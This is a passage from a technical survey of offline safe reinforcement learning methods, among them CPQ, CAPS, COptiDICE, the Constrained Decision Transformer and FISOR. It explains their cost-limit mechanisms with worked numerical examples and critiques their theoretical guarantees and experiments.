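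Q_r − λ₁(Q_c − d) − λ₂(MMD − ξ),

where d is the cost limit and ξ is the permitted discrepancy.

In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, the two multipliers in BEAR-Lag rose alternately. Lowering the cost moved the policy away from the data, which raised λ₂, and moving back toward the data increased the cost, which raised λ₁. If both reach 100, a gain of 1 in predicted reward counts only as much as a reduction of 0.01 in predicted cost. BCQ-Lag did better, but its learning curves still zigzagged. For their later benchmark, Liu and colleagues implemented both methods with the PID controller that reduces delay and overshoot in online training. But even a better controller responds to the critic's estimate, so it cannot correct bias in that estimate.

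### The argument against two separate constraints

Xu and colleagues also argue that combining a cost limit with a distance limit is a mistake in principle. If the data come from both safe and unsafe policies, a policy that stays close to the data will copy some unsafe actions and may exceed the cost limit. Discarding the unsafe trajectories would make the two constraints compatible, but it would also remove many high-reward steps. The best policy might need to combine parts of safe and unsafe trajectories.

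The objection is strongest when the distance limit is tight. In the earlier two-action example, any KL limit below about 0.82 excluded every safe policy. With a looser limit, a policy can satisfy both constraints, but the method relies more on the critics.

### How CPQ works

Xu and colleagues propose Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), which treats unfamiliar actions as if they were unsafe, so that a single cost threshold excludes both unfamiliar and unsafe actions. CPQ does not limit how far the learned policy can move from the policy that collected the data.

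CPQ first needs a way to recognize unfamiliar actions. It trains a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks, on the dataset. The encoder turns a state and action into a normal distribution q over a hidden code z, and the decoder reconstructs the action from the state and the code. Training maximizes

E[log p(a|s, z)] − β D_KL(q(z|s, a)‖N(0, 1)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, weighted by β (unrelated to Le's coefficient), keeps the codes of recorded actions near a standard normal distribution. After training, CPQ samples several actions from the current policy and encodes them. It labels an action unfamiliar if the KL divergence of the action's code from the standard normal exceeds a threshold. For example, a code with standard deviation 0.8 has a divergence of about 0.17 if its mean is 0.5 and about 4.5 if its mean is 3.

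The cost critic then minimizes

E[(Q_c(s, a) − c − γQ_c(s′, a′))²] − α E[Q_c(s, a_u)],

where a_u is an unfamiliar action. The first term is the usual error on recorded steps. The second pushes up the predicted cost of unfamiliar actions, and CPQ raises α until their average reaches 1.5 times the limit. If none of the sampled actions is unfamiliar, only the first term remains.

The reward critic uses the cost critic as a filter. It minimizes

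E[(Q_r(s, a) − r − γ·1[Q_c(s′, a′) ≤ d]·Q_r(s′, a′))²].

The indicator 1[…] equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so an action with a predicted cost above the limit contributes no future reward. The policy applies the same filter and maximizes

E[1[Q_c(s, a) ≤ d]·Q_r(s, a)].

Suppose the limit is 25 and a robot can choose among three actions:

| Action | Predicted reward | Predicted cost | Value with λ = 0.1 | Value in CPQ |
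|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and safe | 10 | 12 | 8.8 | 10 |
| Familiar but unsafe | 18 | 31 | 14.9 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar | 30 | 37.5 (raised from 5) | 26.3 | 0 |

The critic's reward estimate of 30 is unreliable because its training data doesn't include the third action. A Lagrangian method with a multiplier of 0.1 would still choose that action, even with the raised cost, whereas CPQ chooses the first.

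The filter depends on rewards never being negative, which the paper assumes. Otherwise, zero is not a pessimistic value. If the safe action had a value of −5, CPQ's rule would rank either of the other two actions above it.

CPQ's main idea comes from Conservative Q-Learning, a 2020 method that lowers the predicted reward of the policy's actions and raises that of the recorded ones. Simply reversing the signs for cost would raise the predicted cost of every action the policy takes, including familiar ones. Xu and colleagues use the autoencoder to avoid this.

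### What CPQ proves and how it performed

According to the paper's first theorem, a large enough α raises the predicted cost of every unfamiliar action above the limit. The theorem assumes that each of these actions has some probability under the behaviour policy, so it does not cover actions entirely absent from the data. According to the second theorem, the policy's predicted cost ends up at or below the limit in every recorded state. The true cost may be higher if the critic underestimates the cost of familiar actions, because CPQ corrects its estimates only for unfamiliar actions.

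Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and HalfCheetah. The cost was the torque applied to the joints, as if the goal were to prolong the life of the motors. For each robot, they collected 2 million steps, half from a policy that ignored the cost limit and half from a safe policy. They trained the safe policy using CPO with a limit of 30, so the offline experiment relied on an online method for its safe data. They trained each offline algorithm for 500,000 steps and tested it for 10 episodes after every 5,000 steps.

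CPQ earned more reward than BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag on all three robots while meeting the limit. It also worked with several other limits. The comparison included behaviour cloning on the safe half of the data, to check whether CPQ had done more than imitate safe behaviour. But the datasets were large and contained a complete safe policy for each robot, which helps any method that has to tell safe actions from unsafe ones.

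CPQ can retrain on the same dataset for each new limit, which is an advantage over online learning. Xu and colleagues note that an online learner has to collect new data and learn from scratch when the limit changes. "From scratch" slightly overstates the work for CPO, which could continue from its current policy but would still have to run it to gather new batches.

### The distorted cost critic

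The main criticism of CPQ is that raising the cost estimates for some actions also changes the estimates for others. Xu and colleagues themselves call the resulting critic "distorted". The autoencoder sometimes labels a familiar action unfamiliar, and the higher estimates spread to similar actions. This is why CPQ's cost was sometimes well below the limit. In early experiments, Xu and colleagues used the distorted critic with an ordinary multiplier, and it did not work well. The indicator is less sensitive to the distortion, because estimates of 26 and 60 have the same effect when the limit is 25.

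The distortion also spreads to earlier steps, because the target for each step includes the predicted cost of the next. Suppose a familiar action has a true cost of 21, and the policy follows it with an unfamiliar action 20% of the time. If CPQ raises its cost estimate for the unfamiliar action from 10 to 37.5, the target for the familiar one rises by 0.99 × 0.2 × 27.5, or about 5.4. CPQ then estimates the familiar action's cost at 26.4 and rejects it.

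Levine and colleagues had already noted that conservative value penalties tend to make reward estimates much too low. With CPQ, the same excess caution can leave no useful action below the limit. Guo and colleagues describe the method as highly conservative, and Koirala and colleagues call its result on a simulated driving task "trivially safe" because the car earned almost no reward. On some other tasks, however, CPQ exceeded the limit by a wide margin. Its hard threshold makes both failures possible, because a small error near the limit decides whether an action keeps its full value or loses all of it.

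*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) stays close to CPQ's design but brings back a Lagrange multiplier to control the cost. It raises the predicted cost of both unsafe and unfamiliar actions to a threshold and lowers their predicted reward.

### DRCORL: a better model of the data

DRCORL, from Guo and colleagues, returns to penalizing actions for their distance from the data, but measures that distance with a diffusion model. To train this model, the algorithm adds random noise to recorded actions and teaches a network to predict the noise. The model then generates new actions like those in the dataset by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. It can represent several distinct behaviors in the same state, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right.

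Diffusion models are slow because even efficient ones need about ten steps to produce an action. DRCORL therefore uses its diffusion model only during training and deploys a Gaussian policy, which produces an action in one step. The diffusion network's noise prediction shows how to change an action to make it more typical of the data, which is enough to compute the gradient of the KL penalty. DRCORL uses D_KL(π‖π_β), which favours concentrating on one of the behaviours in the data. The opposite direction, D_KL(π_β‖π), would favour covering all of them. If the data included passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, a single Gaussian could cover both only by also covering actions that hit the obstacle.

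DRCORL can use a multiplier, but its main version chooses between objectives according to the predicted cost. It increases reward when the predicted cost is well below the limit and reduces cost when it is well above. In a band around the limit, it averages the gradients for the two objectives. If the gradients conflict, it first removes from each the part that opposes the other. For example, if the reward gradient is (1, 0) and the gradient for reducing cost is (−0.6, 0.8), the corrected gradients are (0.64, 0.48) and (0, 0.8), and their average is (0.32, 0.64). A small enough step in this direction improves both objectives. CPO also changes the direction of its step to gain reward without exceeding the limit, but it calculates the change from a measured cost.

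To guard against underestimating cost, DRCORL trains several cost critics and uses the mean of their predictions plus a multiple of the standard deviation. If three critics predict costs of 20, 24 and 28, the mean is 24 and the standard deviation is about 3.3. With a multiple of 1, the estimate is about 27.3, which puts the policy over a limit of 25. This helps where the predictions differ, but not where they are all too low by a similar amount. DRCORL also raises the predicted cost of all the policy's actions, familiar or not, an approach Xu and colleagues had warned against.

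The paper proves that the new policy's cost exceeds the behaviour policy's by at most

(c_max + γε)√(2D)/(1 − γ)²,

where c_max is the highest cost of a single step, D limits the KL divergence in both directions, and ε is the largest average cost advantage of the behaviour policy's actions, measured relative to the new policy. With γ = 0.99, a maximum cost of 1 and a divergence of 0.01, the permitted increase is about 1,400 even if ε is zero, so this bound is as loose as CPO's. It also starts from the cost of the behaviour policy, which may already be over the limit.

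### LSPC: learning a safe range of actions first

Koirala and colleagues separate safety from reward. Their method, LSPC, first learns to generate low-cost actions and then looks for the most rewarding ones among them. Like CPQ, it uses a variational autoencoder, but it gives each recorded action a weight of

exp(λ(V_c(s) − Q_c(s, a))).

Here λ is a fixed setting, not a multiplier. With λ = 1, an action whose cost is 2 below the state's estimated value gets a weight of 7.4, and one whose cost is 2 above it gets 0.14. The decoder therefore learns mainly to reproduce the lower-cost actions. Codes near the centre of the normal distribution should produce the most typical of these, so the first version, LSPC-S, samples only from that region. The second version, LSPC-O, adds a network that picks the code with the best predicted reward in each state, with a hard bound that keeps the code within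 a small interval around zero.

This design avoids one source of error in CPQ. LSPC trains its critics with implicit Q-learning (IQL), using the target r + γV(s′) for reward and an equivalent target for cost. A separate network estimates V from recorded actions alone, so training the critics doesn't require estimating the value of unfamiliar next actions. LSPC also doesn't need to assign artificial costs to unfamiliar actions, because its decoder rarely produces them.

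LSPC's training does not use the cost limit, however. The width of the interval controls how cautious the policy is, and the designer has to choose it without knowing which width corresponds to a limit of 25. If all the recorded actions in some state are dangerous, the decoder will reproduce the least dangerous ones. On a walking task, LSPC-S averaged 28% over the limit, while LSPC-O, which is also trained to increase reward, had almost no cost. Restricting the codes evidently does not guarantee safety in the way the names of the two versions suggest.

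### CAPS: applying the limit during use

Like LSPC, CAPS trains without a cost limit, but it applies one when the agent acts. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train one policy to maximize reward and another to minimize cost, using any standard offline algorithm. In every state, both policies propose an action. CAPS keeps those that satisfy

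cost so far + Q_c(s, a) ≤ d

and takes the one with the highest predicted reward. If neither passes, it takes the one with the lowest predicted cost.

Suppose the limit is 25 and the robot has already incurred a cost of 15. The reward policy's action has a predicted future cost of 12, for a total of 27, and the cost policy's action has a predicted future cost of 6, for a total of 21. CAPS takes the second action because only its total is within the limit. If the robot had incurred only 10 so far, both actions would stay within the limit, and CAPS would take the one with more reward. The designer can change the limit without retraining. CPQ's filter compares the future cost with the full limit in every state, regardless of the cost the robot has already incurred.

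In CAPS, Q_c is the expected cost of taking an action and then following the cost-minimizing policy, so the filter checks whether the episode can still be finished safely. If Q_c is exact and the same action always has the same result, this rule keeps the cost within the limit whenever that is possible. If results are random, the bound grows by ε for each remaining step, where ε is the largest difference in minimum future cost between two possible results of one action. With 1,000 steps and ε = 0.1, this adds 100 to the bound, which is four times a limit of 25.

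Chemingui and colleagues tested CAPS with critics trained by fitted Q-evaluation, the method of Le and colleagues. Replacing only the reward critic made little difference. When they replaced the cost critic as well, CAPS judged that most actions would exceed the cost limit and earned little reward. The researchers suspect estimation errors, which would suggest that cost estimates need more precision than reward estimates. Another possible cause is that the new critics estimated the cost of continuing with whichever policy proposed the action. Following the reward policy to the end incurs more cost than switching to the cautious one, so even perfect estimates would have led CAPS to reject more actions.

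Adding policies with intermediate weights on cost helped somewhat. Four policies did better than two, but eight added little. Training the policies with a shared network also helped, because it made the cost policy less conservative and the reward policy less risky. CAPS still depends on its cost critic at every step, and a low limit leaves less room for error. It met the limit on 33 of 38 tasks with limits of 20 or 40, but on only 18 with limits of 5 or 10.

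### O3SRL: a multiplier from a short list

Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, return to the game between policy and multiplier. Each round of the 2019 algorithm ran fitted Q-iteration twice and off-policy evaluation four times, which was slow and gave errors many chances to build up. The new method, O3SRL, needs only one call to an ordinary offline learner per round. It replaces each recorded reward with

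r − λ(c − (1 − γ)d)

and lets the learner maximize the result. The constant (1 − γ)d spreads the limit over the episode. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 5, the agent may incur a cost of 0.05 per step without a net penalty.

O3SRL chooses λ from a short list, usually five values between 0 and 5, with an algorithm for repeated choices called EXP3. EXP3 gives each value a probability, draws one, and then multiplies that value's probability by

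exp(−ηV/P),

where V is the estimated value of the policy under the modified reward, P is the probability of drawing that λ, and η is a step size. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If all five have a probability of 0.2, η is 0.01 and V is 10, the chosen value's probability falls to about 0.13. When a policy exceeds the cost limit, V is lower for larger multipliers, so they lose less probability and O3SRL draws them more often.

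EXP3 is a no-regret algorithm, so over many rounds its average result approaches that of the best single choice in hindsight. Chemingui and colleagues use this property to prove that O3SRL approaches the solution of the constrained problem, up to the offline learner's error and the gaps between the listed multipliers. But the proof assumes that V is correct on average, and errors in offline value estimates usually don't average out. The practical version also takes shortcuts, giving the learner only ten training steps per round and keeping the last policy instead of averaging over all of them.

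To see whether changing the multiplier helped, Chemingui and colleagues also trained policies with the multiplier fixed at each of the five values. The table shows the results for a simulated drone that flies in a circle. Reward is scaled so that 1 is about the best return in the data. Normalized cost is the measured cost divided by the limit, so a normalized cost above 1 is a violation.

| Weight on cost | Reward, limit 5 | Normalized cost, limit 5 | Reward, limit 40 | Normalized cost, limit 40 |
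|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 18.18 | 0.90 | 2.27 |
| Second lowest | 0.86 | 16.52 | 0.87 | 2.21 |
| Middle | 0.55 | 2.47 | 0.82 | 1.88 |
| Second highest | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| O3SRL | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

With a limit of 40, every policy trained with a fixed weight either exceeded the limit or left more than 90% of the permitted cost unused. O3SRL used 85% of the permitted cost and earned 25% more reward than the best safe alternative, probably because alternating between weights has a similar effect to using a weight in between. With a limit of 5, O3SRL gained very little over the best fixed weight, but it is still more practical because finding that weight would require running all five policies.

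The designer still has to choose the maximum value in the list. With a maximum of 2 instead of 5, the drone's cost was 13 times the cost limit of 5. With a maximum of 10, the cost fell to zero, but the reward dropped from 0.49 to 0.37. A maximum of 5 worked well across the eight tasks in this test, but the researchers learned that by running the trained policies in simulation. For a real robot or patient, that test would have to take place after deployment.

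## Offline methods that reweight data, condition on a budget or map safe states

Most of the offline methods described so far compare a critic's cost prediction with a limit and steer the policy away from actions whose predicted cost is too high. Other methods change how the policy imitates the data. COptiDICE gives some recorded steps more weight than others. The Constrained Decision Transformer imitates trajectories that match a requested reward and cost. FISOR selects what to imitate based on whether the robot can still avoid a violation.

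### Reweighting visits to states

CPO's surrogate ignores changes in how often the policy visits each state. This works for small steps, but an offline policy may end up far from the behaviour policy. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, therefore optimize the visits themselves. Let ρ(s, a) be the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state s taking action a, which equals d^π(s)π(a|s), and let ρ_D(s, a) be the same share in the dataset. COptiDICE solves

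maximize E_ρ[r(s, a)] − α E_D[f(ρ(s, a)/ρ_D(s, a))]

subject to E_ρ[c(s, a)] ≤ (1 − γ)d.

The factor 1 − γ turns the limit on total cost into a limit per step, so a limit of 25 becomes 0.25 for γ = 0.99. The function f is convex and zero when the ratio is 1, for example f(x) = ½(x − 1)². The second term penalizes unusual states as well as actions. Limiting only the action probabilities would let a policy that differs slightly from the data in every state gradually drift to a part of the floor that the data barely cover.

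A policy cannot spend time in a room without first entering it, so ρ also has to satisfy a flow constraint for every state s′:

Σₐ ρ(s′, a) = (1 − γ)p₀(s′) + γ Σ ρ(s, a)P(s′|s, a)

The left side is the time spent in s′. The right side adds up the ways of getting there, either by starting in s′, with probability p₀(s′), or by arriving from another state.

Lee and colleagues give each flow constraint a multiplier ν(s), which plays the role of a state value, and give the cost limit the usual multiplier λ. The solution is a weight w = ρ/ρ_D for each recorded state and action:

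w(s, a) = max(0, (f′)⁻¹(e(s, a)/α)), with e(s, a) = r − λc + γE[ν(s′)] − ν(s)

The quantity e is an advantage for the penalized reward. With f(x) = ½(x − 1)², the weight is 1 + e/α, or zero if that is negative. For α = 2, an advantage of 1 gives a weight of 1.5, −1 gives 0.5, and −3 gives zero. COptiDICE then trains a policy network to imitate the recorded actions with these weights, so it never has to estimate the value of an action outside the data.

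The same weights give a cost estimate, the average of w times c over the dataset. In the earlier side-passage example, the robot doubled both its chance of turning in and its chance of driving fast once inside, so it drove fast in the passage four times as often. The correct weight for driving fast there is 4, which raises the estimate from 0.1 to the true cost of 0.4, whereas CPO's surrogate gave 0.3.

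### Constraining an upper bound on cost

The weights are estimated from limited data, and Lee and colleagues found that policies often broke the limit when COptiDICE constrained the plain cost estimate. Their final version constrains a pessimistic estimate instead. To compute it, COptiDICE reweights the dataset to make the average of w times c as large as possible, while keeping the KL divergence from the actual dataset below ε and respecting the flow of visits.

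Suppose that 10% of the recorded steps have a cost of 1, the rest have a cost of 0, and every w is 1. Ignoring the flow constraint, setting ε = 0.01 raises the estimated cost per step from 0.10 to about 0.145. If the limit is 0.12, COptiDICE would reject the policy based on this upper bound, even though the plain estimate is within the limit.

The idea comes from CoinDICE, a 2020 method for computing confidence intervals, which makes ε inversely proportional to the size of the dataset. COptiDICE holds the weights w fixed during this step and treats ε as an adjustable setting. This saves computation, but the bound no longer has a stated confidence level. Reweighting also cannot reveal a cost that no sample contains. In the earlier two-action example, both recorded uses of action B happened to have zero cost, so B has zero cost in every reweighted version of that dataset. Only the penalty α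 would then limit the policy's use of B.

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on 10,000 small random problems with a cost limit of 0.1. The behaviour policy had a cost of either 0.09 (safe) or 0.11 (unsafe), and the datasets ranged from 10 to 2,000 trajectories. One competing algorithm estimated the environment's transition probabilities from the data and solved the resulting model exactly. With small datasets, it far exceeded the limit and did not even improve on the behaviour policy's reward. Staying close to the data helped when the behaviour policy was safe. When the behaviour policy was unsafe, only the version with the upper bound generally met the limit, and with very little data, meeting it reduced the reward.

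COptiDICE was also tested on simulated robots, using datasets in which 80% of the trajectories met the cost limit. Plain imitation was mostly safe but earned little reward. COptiDICE without the upper bound earned more but frequently exceeded the limit. With the bound, it met the limit more reliably and still earned much more than imitation. All methods had higher rewards and higher costs when the share of safe trajectories fell to 50% or 20%. The data came from saved versions of an online agent trained under various cost limits, so these experiments, like those with CPQ, depended on earlier online learning.

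### Projecting a policy onto the safe set

PCPO, the variant of CPO that takes a full reward step before correcting the cost, has an offline counterpart called COPO. Polosky, da Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Offline Policy Optimization*, first train a policy for reward alone, using any offline algorithm. They then look for the visit distribution closest to that policy's distribution ρ_R that meets the cost limit:

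minimize D(ρ, ρ_R) subject to average cost per step ≤ the limit

PCPO makes a small projection like this after every batch, using new data each time, whereas COPO has to make the whole change to the policy with one dataset.

The designer can choose the distance D. One option is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move. If a robot on a grid shifts its visits to neighbouring squares that the original policy never entered, the Wasserstein distance is small but the KL divergence is infinite. Polosky and colleagues found that their method worked particularly well where this distance reflects the features that affect cost.

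Like COptiDICE, COPO considers reweighted versions of the data. It allows a divergence of ξ/n for n samples, and ξ = 3.84 gives a 95% confidence bound in the limit of large n. Polosky and colleagues also prove a bound for finite datasets, which they present as the method's main advantage over the 2019 algorithm of Le and colleagues. But that bound's failure probability is at least 6·exp(−ξ/18), which is greater than 1 for ξ = 3.84. A failure probability of 5% requires ξ to be at least 86, and terms for the complexity of the learned functions raise this further. The proof also requires the visit ratios to be bounded, so the data must contain everything the final policy does. The bound applies to a weighted sum of the policy's cost and its distance from the reward-seeking policy, not to cost alone.

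The experiments give more direct support. On a 5 × 5 grid, an agent earned a reward of 1 per step for walking around the outer edge and 0.5 for a smaller inner loop, and incurred a cost of 1 for entering the leftmost or rightmost column. The data were 1,000 trajectories of random movement. Over 100 trials with each of five cost limits, COPO and the algorithm of Le and colleagues both met every limit on average. COPO earned about 9% more reward, and its costs varied less between trials under four of the five limits. In a second test, a two-legged robot had to walk as far as possible without going too fast. The two methods earned similar rewards, but the older algorithm's cost was about 10% higher.

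### When the weights ignore the change in states

COptiDICE and COPO belong to the DICE (distribution correction estimation) family. In large problems with continuous actions, the original DICE methods often earn less reward than critic-based methods. Researchers improved the DICE methods with semi-gradient training. The advantage e contains ν for both the current state s and the next state s′. Semi-gradient training adjusts ν(s) and treats ν(s′) as a fixed target, much as Q-learning does.

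Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025) show in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that after this change the flow constraint no longer holds, and the weights become ratios of action probabilities, π(a|s)/π_β(a|s), instead of ratios of visits. In the side passage, fast driving then has a weight of 2 instead of 4, and the estimated cost is 0.2 when the true cost is 0.4. This error is larger than CPO's, because CPO's advantages at least include the cost that usually follows the extra turns. A multiplier that relies on such an estimate may stay at zero while the policy exceeds the cost limit.

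The semi-gradient weights are still good for choosing actions. The original DICE methods can give zero weight to every recorded action in some state, so the policy learns nothing about what to do there. Kim and colleagues prove that the semi-gradient version keeps at least one action in every state. Their method, CORSDICE, therefore trains the policy with the semi-gradient weights. It then solves the flow equation separately to find a second weight, w(s), which measures how much more often the new policy visits each state. In the side passage w(s) is 2, and multiplying the two weights gives the correct value of 4.

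To check the repair, Kim and colleagues estimated the returns of trained policies for three simulated robots. The typical error fell from 91 to 21 for the hopper, from 88 to 26 for HalfCheetah and from 112 to 9 for the walker. These were errors in reward, but the cost estimate uses the same weights. CORSDICE also kept its average cost within the limit on all 38 tasks of a shared benchmark, while the original COptiDICE did not. CORSDICE requires training two additional networks.

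### Asking for a reward and a cost

For the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), Liu and colleagues train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on recorded trajectories. It learns to predict each action from the last several steps. The input for each step includes the state and the reward and cost still to come in that trajectory. CDT uses neither a critic nor a multiplier.

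After training, the designer supplies the initial targets, such as a reward of 80 and a cost of 10. After each step, the program subtracts that step's reward and cost from the targets. If the robot incurs a cost of 4 early in the episode, the cost target drops to 6, and the network imitates trajectories with a cost of about 6 remaining.

The designer only has to enter a different number to change the limit. In experiments with several robots, the cost of CDT's policies rose and fell with the limit and stayed below it. When the limit exceeded the highest cost in the dataset, the actual cost levelled off. Above that point, a simpler network that received only the state and the limit did worse. Its cost rose sharply on one task, and it earned less reward on others.

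CDT adjusts to the cost accumulated so far in an episode. Unlike CPO, it never measures its average cost during training, so that average can differ from the target without being detected.

The reward and cost targets may conflict. Suppose no trajectory in the data with a cost of 10 or less earned more than 60, and the designer asks for a reward of 80 and a cost of 10. The network has to miss at least one target, and plain imitation doesn't train it to put cost first. Liu and colleagues address this by adding relabelled trajectories to the data. They pick an impossible pair of targets, find the safe trajectory with the most reward, and change its labels to match the pair. If that trajectory earned 60 at a cost of 8, they add 20 to the remaining reward and 2 to the remaining cost at every step, and leave the actions unchanged. The network then learns to respond to impossible targets with the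 best safe behaviour.

The relabelling cut CDT's average normalized cost on five robot tasks by more than half, from 1.54 to 0.72. CDT met the cost limit of 10 on all five tasks with relabelling and exceeded it on all five without. An ordinary decision transformer with only a cost target added averaged 4.42.

Luck is harder to deal with because more data does not help. In the two-action example, action B has a reward of 3 and a cost of either 0 or 2 with equal probability. Suppose the dataset is now large enough to show this accurately. If the designer asks for a reward of 3 and a cost of 0, the only matching trajectories are those where the robot chose B and happened to incur no cost. CDT learns to choose B every time, and its average cost is 1, twice the limit of 0.5. Relabelling would make the problem worse, because the lucky trajectory looks like the best safe one. Liu and colleagues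 remove trajectories with unusually good results and imitate a selection of trajectories near the best one. This can help if luck is rare, but here half of all uses of B are lucky.

The dataset also affects how much the cost target matters. Liu and colleagues compare the highest reward among trajectories within the cost limit with the highest reward among those that reach or exceed it. If the highest reward is 60 for the safe trajectories and 90 for the others, a policy trained to maximize reward will tend to break the limit. When Liu and colleagues removed the high-reward unsafe trajectories, ordinary offline algorithms with no cost limit became much safer, so a dataset without such trajectories is a poor test of whether a method can control cost.

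### Learning from every safe trajectory

Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that CDT treats reward and cost alike, although reward is a target and cost is a limit. A network given a cost target of 10 learns mainly from trajectories with a cost of about 10, and there may be few of them. These trajectories are also so close to the limit that a small error can exceed it.

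B2R first discards every trajectory that exceeds the cost limit. For each trajectory it keeps, it adds a constant to the remaining cost at every step, so that the trajectory starts with exactly the limit. With a limit of 10, a trajectory with a total cost of 3 starts at 10 and ends with 7 unused, and one with a total cost of 9 starts at 10 and ends with 1 unused. When the designer enters 10, the network can use what it learned from both trajectories.

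Su and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a simplified driving task that rewards speed but penalizes speeds above 10. A network trained only on drives at exactly 10 kept overcorrecting and often exceeded the limit. B2R also trained on slower drives and kept a steady speed below the limit.

The limit now determines which trajectories remain and how their labels change, so each new limit requires retraining. CDT's main convenience was avoiding this retraining. Discarding unsafe trajectories also loses their useful parts, as Xu and colleagues had warned.

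Su and colleagues give a theorem that B2R's expected cost stays below the limit if the planned cost is at least δ/2 under the limit and the prediction errors over an episode add up to less than δ. These assumptions are too weak for the conclusion. With a limit of 10 and δ = 4, the planned cost could be 8 and the accumulated error 3, for a true cost of 11. Stronger evidence comes from the experiments, in which B2R met its limits on 35 of 38 benchmark tasks.

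### Adding critics to the transformer

The Q-learning penalized transformer (QPT) keeps the unsafe trajectories and uses critics to pick out their useful parts. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train a transformer like CDT's to minimize

imitation error − α₁Q_r(s, a) + α₂Q_c(s, a),

where a is the action that the transformer proposes. The first term keeps the policy near the data, and the other two favour actions with more predicted reward and less predicted cost. When the robot acts, QPT tries several pairs of targets at once, which produces several candidate actions. It keeps those whose predicted cost is within the remaining cost target and takes the one with the highest predicted reward. The designer no longer has to guess a reward target that suits the cost limit.

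Hu and colleagues added these parts one at a time for a hopping robot with a speed limit. The transformer with relabelled data had a reward of 0.54 and a normalized cost of 0.65. Adding the reward critic raised these to 0.85 and 0.99, with the cost just inside the limit. Adding the cost critic instead lowered them to 0.15 and 0.22. With both critics and the choice among candidates, the reward was 0.88 and the cost 0.45. QPT also stayed within the limit on all 38 benchmark tasks, although the researchers chose which configuration to report after seeing the test results.

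The critics reintroduce a source of error that CDT had avoided. To train them, QPT keeps two estimates of each value and uses the lower one, a standard precaution against overestimating reward. For cost, however, using the lower estimate can hide a violation. If the two cost critics predict 20 and 28, QPT trains toward 20, and a limit of 25 appears to be met.

The theory behind QPT requires a nearly deterministic environment. Its bound on the excess cost contains the term ε(1/α + 3)H², where ε is the probability that a step has an unexpected result, α is the probability that the behaviour policy achieves the target, and H is the length of the episode. With ε = 0.001, α = 0.1 and 100 steps, the term equals 130, before subtracting the improvement due to the critics. The true cost cannot exceed 100, because the theorem assumes a cost of at most 1 per step.

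### A low average with rare disasters

All the methods in this section so far limit the average cost, as CPO does. Suppose a delivery car's reward depends only on its speed through a crossing, with 10 for driving fast and 6 for driving slowly. A pedestrian is crossing on one trip in a hundred. A slow car can stop, but a fast one hits the pedestrian, which incurs a cost of 1,000.

A car that always drives fast has an average cost of 10. With a limit of 25, this is the best policy, and CPO with perfect estimates would choose it. Lowering the limit to 5 doesn't make the fast trips safer. The car could meet that limit by driving fast on a random half of its trips, and it would still hit someone on one trip in 200.

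A state-wise limit requires the car to avoid violations at every step. If the car can see the pedestrian in time, it should slow down for the pedestrian and drive fast otherwise. It then earns 9.96 on average and never hits anyone. The average limit also allows this policy, but the optimal policy under that limit is to always drive fast, which earns 0.04 more. If a parked van hides the pedestrian, the car can rule out a collision only by driving slowly on every trip, and its reward drops to 6. In a world with many small unavoidable risks, a strict state-wise limit may leave no useful policy.

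### Mapping the states where safety is still possible

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, replace the average limit with a state-wise one. Their method, FISOR, borrows from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a technique in control engineering for finding the states from which a system can stay safe. It starts with a violation score h(s), which is positive in unsafe states and zero or negative in safe ones. The hazard value of a state is

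V_h(s) = min over policies of the highest h that the robot will reach from s.

If V_h(s) is zero or less, the state is feasible, meaning some policy can avoid every future violation. If V_h(s) is positive, a violation is unavoidable. The hazard value of an action, Q_h(s, a), is defined the same way, except that the robot takes action a first.

An ordinary cost critic could in principle also identify feasible states, since a state is feasible when its lowest expected cost is zero. But costs are never negative, and a network's estimates are rarely exactly zero, so nearly every state would look slightly unsafe. The hazard value avoids this problem because it can be clearly negative for safe states. When Zheng and colleagues replaced it with a cost critic, a simulated car's normalized reward on a running task fell from 0.73 to −0.33, because the policy treated too many states as infeasible.

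FISOR learns the hazard values from recorded steps by moving Q_h(s, a) toward

(1 − γ)h(s) + γ max(h(s), V_h(s′)).

It then has three rules for how strongly the policy should imitate each recorded action:

| State | Recorded action | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible, V_h(s) ≤ 0 | Stays safe, Q_h(s, a) ≤ 0 | exp(α₁A_r(s, a)) |
| Feasible, V_h(s) ≤ 0 | Leads to a violation, Q_h(s, a) > 0 | 0 |
| Infeasible, V_h(s) > 0 | Any | exp(−α₂A_h(s, a)) |

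A_r is the reward advantage, and A_h is the hazard advantage, Q_h − V_h. In a feasible state, FISOR's policy imitates the safe actions, especially those with high reward. In an infeasible state, it ignores reward and favours actions with a lower hazard value. CPO's recovery step also ignores reward, but for the whole policy rather than only in infeasible states.

The policy is a diffusion model like the one that DRCORL uses in training. FISOR multiplies the usual loss by the weight w(s, a) from the table:

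minimize E[w(s, a) · ‖z − z_θ(a_k, s, k)‖²]

Here z is random noise, a_k is the recorded action after adding noise of level k, and z_θ is the network's estimate of that noise. Zheng and colleagues prove that a model trained this way generates actions with probability proportional to π_β(a|s)w(s, a). Since the weights multiply the behaviour policy's probabilities, the learned policy stays near the data without a separate penalty. When the robot acts, FISOR generates 16 candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest hazard value.

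Training the hazard critic, the reward critic and the policy separately avoids the feedback between policy and multiplier that made BEAR-Lagrangian unstable. Without the third rule, the normalized cost on one navigation task rose from 0.33 to 5.46, because the robot had not learned what to do in dangerous states. Replacing the diffusion model with a Gaussian policy raised the cost to 2.82.

### How strict the learned map is

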